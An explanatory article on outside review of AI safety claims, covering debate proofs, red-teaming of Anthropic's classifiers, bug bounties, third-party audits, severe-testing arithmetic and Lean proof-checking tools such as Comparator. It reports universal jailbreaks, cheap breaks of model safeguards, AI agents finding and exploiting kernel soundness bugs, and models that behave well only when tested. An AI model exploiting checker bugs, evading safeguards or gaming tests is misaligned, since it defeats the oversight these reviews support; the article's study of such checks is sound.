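# Public Review of Formal Proofs and Open Attempts to Break AI Safety Claims

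## Safety claims, formal proofs and outside reviewers

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, or a method for making AI systems safe, will not produce a specified harm under stated conditions. People support such claims with formal proofs, adversarial testing, or both. A formal proof is an argument written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for cases in which the claim fails. The people who make a claim usually do the first checks themselves. Public review starts when someone else examines the proof or attacks the system.

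In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to go beyond a developer's own review. A developer may fail to foresee the risks of its own system, and a developer competing for market position has an interest in finding its own precautions sufficient. But outside checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping capable AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attack study of its central claim. The sample is small and had only one reader, but even at the top of Navaie's confidence interval, 27.8%, such checks would be uncommon.

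### Three kinds of safety claim

Some safety claims are theorems about a mathematical model. One example comes from debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debate protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that may use exponentially more. The code in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a formal proof that the main protocol works.

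In that protocol, two players, Alice and Bob, debate the result of a long computation that involves chance. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is a one. If Bob accepts it, the protocol draws the bit with that probability and moves on. If he objects, the judge, Vera, checks that step and her verdict ends the debate. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the answer. Vera therefore checks at most one step, however long the computation is, and the theorem guarantees that an honest player gets the right answer accepted with at least a fixed probability, whatever the other player does.

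The theorem, however, is about the mathematical objects Alice, Bob and Vera, not trained AI systems. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that the debate method assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The 2024 protocols relax the requirement on computing power but still need an honest player. More generally, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, a proof about a mathematical model covers a deployed system only if the system can do nothing that the model cannot do. No proof inside the model can establish this, because it is a claim about the physical world.

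A second kind of claim is based on measurement. Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content such as help with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Anthropic staff, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest version of these classifiers. No attack drew answers to all eight forbidden test questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

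How much that means depends on what counted as a break and who did the attacking. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unprotected model's answer did. An attack that succeeded on six or seven of the eight questions would count as a "high-risk vulnerability" but would not contradict the headline claim. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme likewise found no attack on an intermediate version of the classifiers that worked in full on all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks (attack strategies that work across many questions) for that version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

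Claims about a whole system in use usually need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. In 2025 Anthropic made this kind of argument about sabotage, the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company called that risk "very low but not negligible" and extended the assessment to future models within a specified scope. Such a conclusion has to come from reasoning that combines test results with assumptions about what the models can do and how people use them, because it can't be proved as a theorem or settled by a single experiment. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, assessed that reasoning from outside in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). No program can check whether the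 evidence supports the conclusion, so the reviewers had to judge that themselves.

### What a proof assistant checks

For theorems there is such a program. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Rocq and Isabelle are two of them, and Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most widely used in mathematics according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A complete Lean theorem can take two lines:

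```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem and then gives its formal statement, one plus one equals two, between the colon and `:=`. The second line is the proof. `rfl`, short for reflexivity, makes Lean work out both sides and check that they are equal. If the 2 were a 3, Lean would report an error.

*AIProver* (2026) explains that Lean represents a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A type is a category, like "whole number", and a term is something that belongs to it. The command `rfl` is a tactic, a small program that builds a term. Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks that the term belongs to the type. *Trust*, a page in an online guide to how Lean checks proofs, explains that nobody needs to trust the tactics, however complicated, because the kernel checks what they produce. In principle,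 the same is true of a proof written by an AI system. In practice, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category and recommends stricter checks for them, because code in a proof file can exploit bugs or interfere with the computer that runs it.

A reader who relies on the kernel must still trust that the logic and its axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof, are sound. Anyone can type `#print axioms` and a theorem's name to see which axioms the proof uses, and the Lean Language Reference lists three that are standard and harmless. If an author has written `sorry` in place of an argument, the gap appears in the output as an extra axiom. The kernel's code may also contain a soundness bug, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, so some people recheck important proofs with checkers that others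 wrote independently. The reader also has to trust the hardware and the operating system. If the theorem concerns a program, the proof covers the program as written in Lean, so whoever runs the compiled version has to trust the compiler too.

These checks don't establish that the theorem is the right one. Someone could rename the theorem in the two lines above `system_is_safe` and change nothing else, and Lean would still accept it, because the name plays no part in the check. The kernel would still have confirmed only that one plus one equals two. A formal statement that does not match its informal description is called a misformalisation. Real cases are harder to spot, because the error is usually in the definitions that the statement uses.

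*AIProver*, which concerns software for translating written mathematics into Lean, divides the checking between Lean and a separate judge. Lean checks that the kernel accepts the file and that no placeholder remains. The judge decides whether the formal statement matches the original theorem, with no assumption added and no condition dropped. The debate proof also needs this second check, because its formal version leaves out the limits on memory, counts only certain queries towards running time, and defines one technical condition differently from the paper. The front page of *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists these differences, so readers can decide whether they matter without having to find them by comparing the code with the paper line by line.

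### A fault report from discovery to correction

An invented case shows how outsiders find and fix such problems. A company is about to release an AI agent and publishes a Lean proof that the agent never runs a dangerous command unless every reviewer assigned to that command has approved it. The proof and the program are in a repository, a public, versioned store that outsiders can propose changes to. The company's red team, a group assigned to make the claim fail, has spent weeks trying to get a command past a reviewer without success.

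A graduate student reads the definitions and notices that "every assigned reviewer has approved" is logically true when no reviewers are assigned. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the agent can still run a dangerous command that no human has looked at.

The student reports this in the repository's issue tracker, a public list where anyone can report a fault and see the reply, and attaches a short example. A maintainer, one of the people who control what goes into the repository, runs the example and confirms the fault. The student then opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before the maintainers accept it. Her change adds a condition to the theorem that the list must contain at least one reviewer. The old proof now fails because the program lets commands through when the list is empty. The company's engineers have to repair the program and prove the theorem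 again. Lean checks the new proof, a second person reads the new definition, and a maintainer merges the change. The old version and the discussion stay public, so anyone who relied on the earlier theorem can see what it failed to cover.

The student may also earn money if the company runs a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A bounty can also pay for a plain refutation of a safety claim. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bounty on an earlier version of its safeguard.

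### Who the outsiders are

Volunteers and academics do much of the work on public proofs. The Simons Foundation describes a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend had been proving individual steps, and participants in a two-week workshop in 2025 finished the rest. The debate proof drew on the same community. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced it on the Lean users' public chat as "a fairly simple theorem", thanked Eric Wieser for a careful review, and answered another member's question about the definitions within two hours.

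Paid testers mostly attack systems. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to break the safeguards of leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Evaluation organisations such as METR and FAR.AI employ staff to test AI systems and publish the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives FAR.AI's estimates of what it would cost an attacker to get four models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of two models held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

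Outside reviewers now also include AI agents. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean's developers fixed three soundness issues in a single 2026 release after AI adversarial testing found them and OpenAI reported them. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these issues into two working proofs of a contradiction. Whether a reviewer counts as an outsider depends on whose claim is under review, so OpenAI is an outsider when it tests Lean but not when it tests its own models.

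Reviewers are not independent simply because they are unpaid or work outside the company. An invitation from the developer mainly gives them access. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company can see inside its own systems but lacks credibility when it vouches for them, while third parties may be credible but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, describing its member companies' practices in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), says that outside assessments may build confidence in safety claims and supplement the companies' expertise. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are less comfortable with the arrangement. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, they argue that the company controls the terms whether it only gives evaluators access or commissions and pays them.

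METR depends on the AI companies it assesses even though they do not pay it. It takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses their models heavily for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it says that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much the omissions mattered.

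Payment affects reviewers differently depending on what it rewards. A bounty hunter is paid for finding a flaw, while an auditor who hopes the same company will hire it again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for other ways of paying for audits. Legislation may not remove this conflict of interest. Illinois will require large developers to retain an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the developers will apparently still hire the auditors themselves.

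In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees, which goes further than inviting outsiders to test a model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, support the idea on the condition that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and that developers may remove only sensitive information, never a finding because it is unfavourable. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside the companies, on the companies' terms, will come to ask mostly the questions that matter to developers.

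## Why surviving an attempt at refutation counts as evidence

An evaluator who asks only the questions a developer is ready for will probably find nothing wrong, whether or not the system is safe, so outsiders learn very little from a clean result. The philosopher Karl Popper noticed a similar weakness in the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalled that friends who admired these thinkers saw the theories confirmed by whatever happened. But a theory that would have fitted any outcome gains no support from fitting the one that occurred.

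### Severe tests

Popper treated scientific claims as conjectures and experiments as attempts to refute them. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, turned this idea into a requirement for evidence. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim if they agree with it and if the claim would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false. A test that meets the second condition is severe. If the method was practically certain to produce agreement, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

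One of her examples is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, in which more than 100 patients signed up for treatments tailored to them by a model. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had developed the model to predict how tumours would respond to chemotherapy. Researchers usually check such a model on samples they did not use to build it. A student at Duke warned that the researchers had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. A model could hardly fail a check on samples chosen that way. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the samples for building the model separate from those for testing it, the model predicted no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result because they had not followed his method, but that departure made their check informative.

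Trying hard to find a flaw does not make a test severe. Some readers take Popper to mean that a sincere attempt at refutation is enough, but Mayo (2025) rejects that reading in *Severe Testing*. Mayo (2006) had already complained that Popper limited himself to deductive logic and so had no way to show that any particular test was severe.

The 1,700 hours of red-team attacks on Anthropic's classifiers measure effort, but the severity of the test depends on whether those testers, with the tools they had, would probably have found a universal jailbreak if there was one. There is some reason to doubt this, because expert testers found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the classifiers and bounty hunters did not. The bounty hunters' failure was therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it may have looked at the time.

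People are also unreliable critics of their own work. Mayo observes that most of us are uninterested in finding flaws in ideas we like, and sometimes resist looking for them. The sociologist Robert K. Merton looked to the scientific community to make up for this. As Navaie recounts, Merton described four norms of science in 1942: sharing findings openly, judging claims by method rather than authority, disinterestedness, and organised scepticism. Under the last of these, a community arranges for claims to face criticism, so that nobody has to rely on the author's self-doubt.

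### How much a failed attack should raise confidence

Mayo (2004) also states the principle in terms of errors, saying that there is good reason to think an error is absent if a check did not find it but very probably would have if it were there. A short calculation shows how much that probability matters.

Let p be a reader's confidence, before a review, that a claim is true. Let d be the chance that the review finds a flaw if one exists. Assume that reviewers never break a true claim by mistake. A true claim then always survives, which happens with probability p. A false claim survives only if the review misses the flaw, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The reader's confidence after a review that finds nothing is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

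P(true | no flaw found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. For a reader who starts out 80% confident, the theorem gives the following results.

| Review that finds no flaw | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, d = 0.1 | 0.82 |
| One reviewer, d = 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Three independent reviewers, d = 0.5 each | 0.97 |
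| Three reviewers who miss the same flaws, d = 0.5 each | 0.89 |

Three independent reviewers who each miss half of all flaws will all miss a given flaw an eighth of the time, so d, their combined chance of catching it, is 0.875. If they all miss the same flaws, the second and third reviewers add nothing and d stays at 0.5. This might happen because they trained in the same place or use the same attack software.

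Publication by itself adds almost nothing. It lets outsiders look for flaws in a proof or a model, but d depends on whether anyone did and how good they were. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and says that other mathematicians ignore most of them. If nobody is known to have examined a claim, a careful reader should take d to be close to zero and stay at about 80%. A record of who looked, which parts they examined and what tools they used would justify a higher figure.

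Where a failure could be catastrophic, even 98% confidence in a safety claim may be far too low. To go from 80% to 99.9% confidence, a reader would need a review that catches 99.6% of flaws, or eight fully independent reviewers who each catch half. Few reviewers of AI systems could credibly claim to meet either standard.

Selective reporting also lowers d. Suppose a company hires five independent red teams, each with a d of 0.9, and publishes only one report, from a team that found nothing. If the system is unsafe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five teams will miss the flaw. A reader who sees only the clean report but knows about all five teams should therefore be about 91% confident that the system is safe, rather than the 98% they would wrongly arrive at if they thought there was only one team.

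Mayo would not accept this formula as a measure of severity, because for her severity describes how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. A claim that starts at 20% and survives a review with a d of 0.9 rises to 71%. An untested claim that starts at 80% is still more probable, even though the reviewed claim has passed a demanding test. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system needs the probability, but severity is a better guide to which claim most needs another review.

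Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers defend Bayesian tests that use the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two rival hypotheses. Mayo objects that the Bayes factor ignores how researchers collected the data, including whether they kept collecting it until they liked the result, and that the two hypotheses may leave out other possibilities. For example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. Compared with that hypothesis, the claim that 90% of swans are white has infinitely strong support, even though one swan barely tests it.

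The swan example carries over to safety claims. In the formula, "false" covers every way the claim could be false, so d is an average over the possible flaws, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the described conclusion of a formal proof, with the remaining doubt split equally between gaps in the argument and misformalisation. Lean's kernel catches practically all gaps but cannot detect misformalisation, so its approval raises the reader's confidence to 89%. A second proof checker would hardly change that, even if it shared none of the first one's faults. A person who would notice a misformalisation nine times out of ten could raise it to 99% by checking the statement and finding nothing wrong.

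### Do machine-checked proofs need readers?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that confidence in a mathematical proof comes almost entirely from other people examining and using it. They were computer scientists arguing against program verification, the use of formal proofs to show that software does what it should. In their view, a proof starts to become credible only when its author shows it to other people. Colleagues hear it at a blackboard, and referees and reviewers read it later. Mathematicians who accept the theorem restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Each of these uses is another chance to find an error.

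Finding an error in a proof can take years. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. Expert reviewers can also miss an error they badly want to find. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same mathematical object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a fault in the other's, even though one of the proofs had to be wrong. A third group's independent proof later agreed with the Americans, which led the Japanese group to withdraw and reconsider.

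According to the 1979 paper, program verifications would never get even this imperfect scrutiny, because they were long and shallow and nobody would choose to read one or explain it to a friend. Changing one line of a program might also make its verification worthless, whereas mathematicians can reuse a theorem for decades. The paper gives the example of a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer could accept the proof only on faith.

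They also objected that even if people were willing to read the proofs, someone would still have to translate informal requirements into a formal program, and no formal method can check that step. The step can be large. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. Finally, they feared that engineers who believed a program to be provably correct would remove the safeguards that limit the damage from failures. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected none.

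In the 1977 conference version of their paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis already said that verification was bound to fail in its main purpose, but they also saw "every reason to believe" that social mechanisms could make it more like real mathematics. By 1979 they had concluded that verification could have no social process comparable to that of mathematics.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) replied in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that the gloomy predictions had largely turned out to be wrong. By then, researchers had verified hardware components, parts of operating systems and a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The paper draws on a comparison W. D. Maurer made in 1979. Programmers trust the machine code a compiler produces without reading it, because they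 trust the compiler. In the same way, people can trust a long formal proof without reading it if they have good reason to trust the program that checks it.

Asperti and colleagues also point to a case in which the social process was not enough. Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, that relied on a great deal of computation. After three years of work, the reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed it was correct but said they could not check it thoroughly. Hales then began a project to produce a formal proof. For an argument of that size, a machine is likely to have a much higher d than human referees, at least for errors in individual steps.

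Their proposed settlement separates two jobs of a traditional proof, certifying that a statement is true and explaining why. A computer can do the certifying, leaving people to look for an explanation. On the translation from informal requirements, they side with Maurer, who held that a correctness proof has a formal part and an informal part and that neither is valid without the other. This concedes a good deal to the 1979 paper, since somebody still has to read the specification even if nobody reads the proof.

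Richard Lipton looked back at the dispute in *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton 2019), after the computer scientist Harry Lewis asked to include the 1979 paper in an anthology and passed on a colleague's complaint about its "polemical overreach". Lipton admits to mixed feelings but stands by the main points. He argues that a proof should advance understanding as well as establish correctness. His best example is Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Several mathematicians understood it within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted her methods to twenty-four dimensions. Lipton thinks such a proof needs no machine check. That is probably too generous, but adapting an argument to a new problem does test it in ways that a referee's reading may not.

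He also repeats the question of who proves that the specification is correct. Asperti and colleagues have no formal answer, and nobody else could have one. The prediction that verification would fail has held up less well. One reader replied to Lipton with the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core. Researchers had tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs and looks for compilers that handle them wrongly. Csmith found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tried, but none in CompCert's verified part after about six years of processor time. Csmith's record on the other compilers shows that it was good at finding such errors, so this was a severe test in Mayo's sense.

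For a safety claim, the 1979 argument still applies to everything the kernel can't check. A company that publishes a formal proof about its AI system can let a machine check the steps, but it needs people to read, reuse and attack the definitions. Formal proofs can attract such people, contrary to what De Millo and colleagues thought. Volunteers helped to prove the prime number theorem in Lean, for example. But that theorem is famous, and a proof about one company's software may have trouble finding readers.

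### Hostile replication in AI safety

Navaie applies this reasoning to research on AI safety and alignment. Most AI research is meant to show that a system can do something, and a good average score is reasonable evidence for that. A safety claim is that a system will not do something even when people try to make it. Failures then matter more than the average, because a system with a 99.9% success rate may still fail in the one case that the claim was supposed to exclude. Navaie concludes that researchers should treat a safety result as provisional until it has survived a hostile replication, in which an independent team repeats the work and tries to refute its conclusion.

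This demand is part of a proposed code of eight principles:

1. Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material and a four-level scale of disclosure.
2. Report all results, including negative ones, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Make no claim stronger than the evidence for it.
4. Provide everything needed for replication, and commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim.
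5. Maintain datasets and models as versioned resources that others can cite and use.
6. Make red-team review the default, publish the critiques and reward people who find flaws.
7. Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
8. Separate speculation from established fact.

The requirements increase with the stakes of the claim. Someone with an early idea only has to label conjectures as such, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a simple list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs an independent replication or an adversarial check. The full code applies to claims that people use to justify deploying a system.

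The second and fourth principles raise d the most. Full reporting stops a company from showing only the most favourable of five red-team reports, and an independent replication may catch what the original team missed. Navaie also wants a lottery to decide which important claims outsiders must verify, so that a laboratory cannot avoid scrutiny of its strongest claims by presenting them as less important.

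The main evidence that the field lacks such checks is Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited any (95% confidence interval 0 to 27.8%). Four were about training models from human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and one about robustness. Navaie coded all ten alone, so we don't yet know whether a second reader would have made the same judgements. A study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

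The measure also misses any later attack on these claims, because a paper cannot cite a replication done after it appears. The pilot therefore shows only that the papers reached their readers without independent checks, and others may have checked them since.

The pilot also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth. Only the three red-teaming papers and the one on robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results. Alignment researchers seem quite willing to say what might be wrong with their work, but the sampled papers outside the fields that specialise in attacks did not report trying to make that work fail.

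Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, on a scale from 0 to 2. The discussion incorrectly says that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The published averages are 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. These higher averages still don't show that the field verifies its work independently, because the scoring guide gives a 1 for strong internal checks with no independent replication.

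If only one laboratory submits to hostile replication, it spends time and money while its competitors move ahead. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences require such replication for important safety claims and that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent results. Nobody has yet tested whether the code as a whole leads to better research, and Navaie presents it as a proposal that needs that test.

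### Systems too open-ended to test completely

Even severe testing of a general-purpose AI system covers only a tiny part of the effectively unlimited range of inputs people can give it. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for these systems. The code's stated aim is the more modest one of producing records that outsiders can inspect and contest. Navaie compares this with clinical trials, which cannot include every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable.

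The comparison is partly fair, but the objection holds against only some safety claims. Suppose a system fails on one input in a thousand. Testers who try 3,000 inputs drawn at random from normal use have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they see none, they have severely tested the claim that the system fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, however many inputs they left untried. But if the system fails on one input in a million, the same tests have only a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure. A reader who was 80% confident that no such rare failure existed should still be about 80% confident afterwards. At a million requests a day, such a system would fail about once a day.

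3,000 clean results can support a claim about a failure rate, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the system ever fails. Mayo makes a similar distinction when she asks researchers to report how large an error their test could have detected. A company that wants to claim that its system never fails needs a proof about a model of the system and evidence that the real system behaves like the model.

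Random testing is also a poor measure of the risk from attackers, who do not choose their inputs at random. A skilled red team may find a one-in-a-million failure quickly because it knows where such failures tend to occur. Its d is therefore higher than its number of attempts would suggest, but only for the kinds of attack it knows. A new technique can invalidate the conclusion at any time, so a claim about resistance to attack should specify which attacks the testers tried and when.

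The hardest case is a model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Navaie warns that a pass by such a model may itself be evidence of deception, but this holds only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than a safe one, for example because safe models sometimes fail through incompetence. If a safe model always passes, a pass cannot lower confidence in safety. Either way, repeating the test would not help, because every repetition would miss the same flaw. Reviewers would have to devise tests that the model cannot recognise, or find evidence that does not depend on how it behaves when tested.

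## Rechecking the proof with independent programs

A formal proof is evidence that does not depend on how a system behaves in tests, but many formal proofs are now too long for anyone to read, so people have to rely on the program that checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line per second without stopping.

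Readers therefore rely on a series of programs, any of which may have faults. An honest author is unlikely to find by accident a fault that makes a false theorem look proved, but an AI system rewarded when Lean accepts its proof might search for one.

### From source code to independent checker

The chain starts with source code, the text that a person or an AI system writes. A reader first has to check that Lean processed the right text. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends checking that the project compiles without errors and that the build includes the file with the main theorem.

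Lean then elaborates the source code by translating it into terms of a small core language and filling in what the author left out. For `1 + 1 = 2`, the elaborator determines that the numerals are natural numbers and which kind of addition the plus sign stands for. Tactics such as `rfl` run at this stage. Metaprograms also run at this stage; these are programs inside a proof file that can add notation, change how Lean reads later lines, or do almost anything else on the user's computer. According to the Lean Language Reference, building a library written by a determined attacker can compromise the whole system, after which no check on that computer can be trusted.

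The elaborator sends each definition and theorem to the kernel, which should reject any invalid term. The kernel's most complicated task is handling inductive types, which authors define by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel uses each such definition to generate a rule for reasoning by induction. This work is hardest for nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees.

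Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, the reader can list the axioms its proof uses. Any axiom needs an explanation unless it is one of the three standard ones, which let a proof treat logically equivalent statements as equal, pick a member of any type that has one, and treat related objects as equal when grouping them together.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this list is worth reading. It presents a very short "proof" that Lean's editor marked as correct. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, more quickly, by running compiled code. For one operation on text, the two methods gave different answers, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof specified that the compiled result be accepted without checking. The list of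 axioms recorded this as a fourth entry. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days.

Rute (2025) asked on the Lean users' public chat for a checker that would work out the axioms on its own, because the existing command for printing them was user-interface code that might have bugs.

A reader can separate a proof from everything that ran during elaboration by exporting it. A program called lean4export writes the finished definitions, statements and proof terms to a plain data file. Unlike a compiled Lean file, the export cannot contain code that runs when another program loads it.

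Independent checkers read the export and recheck every term. The most widely used is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes it as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official kernel. The lean4lean checker runs 20% to 50% slower than that kernel but can check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

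### How Comparator ties a proof to a statement

An independent checker can confirm that a file proves a theorem, but the theorem may not be the one the reader has in mind. A metaprogram could change what the notation in a statement means, so that the source code looks right but every checker correctly accepts a proof of something else. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, has a tool called Comparator that guards against this by making the reader write the statement.

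The reader puts the theorem in a "challenge" file, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```lean
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := sorry
```

The person or AI system that claims to have a proof supplies a "solution" file, which states the same theorem and proves it. The reader also says which axioms the proof may use. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the program then goes through the following steps:

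1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result.
2. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way, so that any hostile code in it runs inside a sandbox.
3. It compares the two exports. Every definition on which the challenge's statement depends must be identical in the solution.
4. It traces which axioms the proof uses and rejects any that the reader did not permit.
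5. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the reader has switched this on, through nanoda.

A solver who redefined addition to make the theorem easier would fail at the third step. A solver who used `sorry` in place of part of the argument would fail at the fourth, because `sorry` counts as an axiom.

The guarantee holds only if the reader trusts the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the solution beforehand, since code in the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox, operating system and hardware must also work, and at least one of the kernels that Comparator runs must be correct. If nanoda is off, that kernel must be Lean's own.

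Comparator offers less protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a conjecture is true. The challenge might ask for an answer and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to that answer. The reader expects "true" or "false", but a solver could give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation says that a person or another program must always look at what the solver filled in.

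Comparator also cannot detect a misformalisation in the challenge. If the company in the earlier example had put its original theorem in the challenge, with the gap for an empty list of reviewers, its proof would have passed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, makes the related point that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal only after further tests. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had systematically run those tests on the code.

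Comparator still saves people reviewing a safety claim a lot of reading, because the challenge file may be only a few pages long no matter how long the proof is. The Lean FRO built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems solve mathematical problems, and Lean's AI formalization leaderboard uses it to judge submissions.

### The search for soundness bugs in 2026

All of these checks fail if the kernels have soundness bugs, which let them accept false proofs. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) that AI models later became very good at finding bugs, at the same time as people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one to avoid writing a difficult proof.

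In March 2026 Stérin and others used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven proofs of a false statement in Rocq, but they found none in Lean's official kernel. The Rocq results show that the method could find bugs that allow such proofs, so finding none in Lean was evidence in Lean's favour, although that evidence was out of date within four months.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement as proved, but only if the two ran in the same process. That day's release notes describe the danger as limited, because such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to cheat and Comparator runs the two in separate processes.

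The next bug could get past Comparator. It was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a repository containing a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance and without any `sorry`. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

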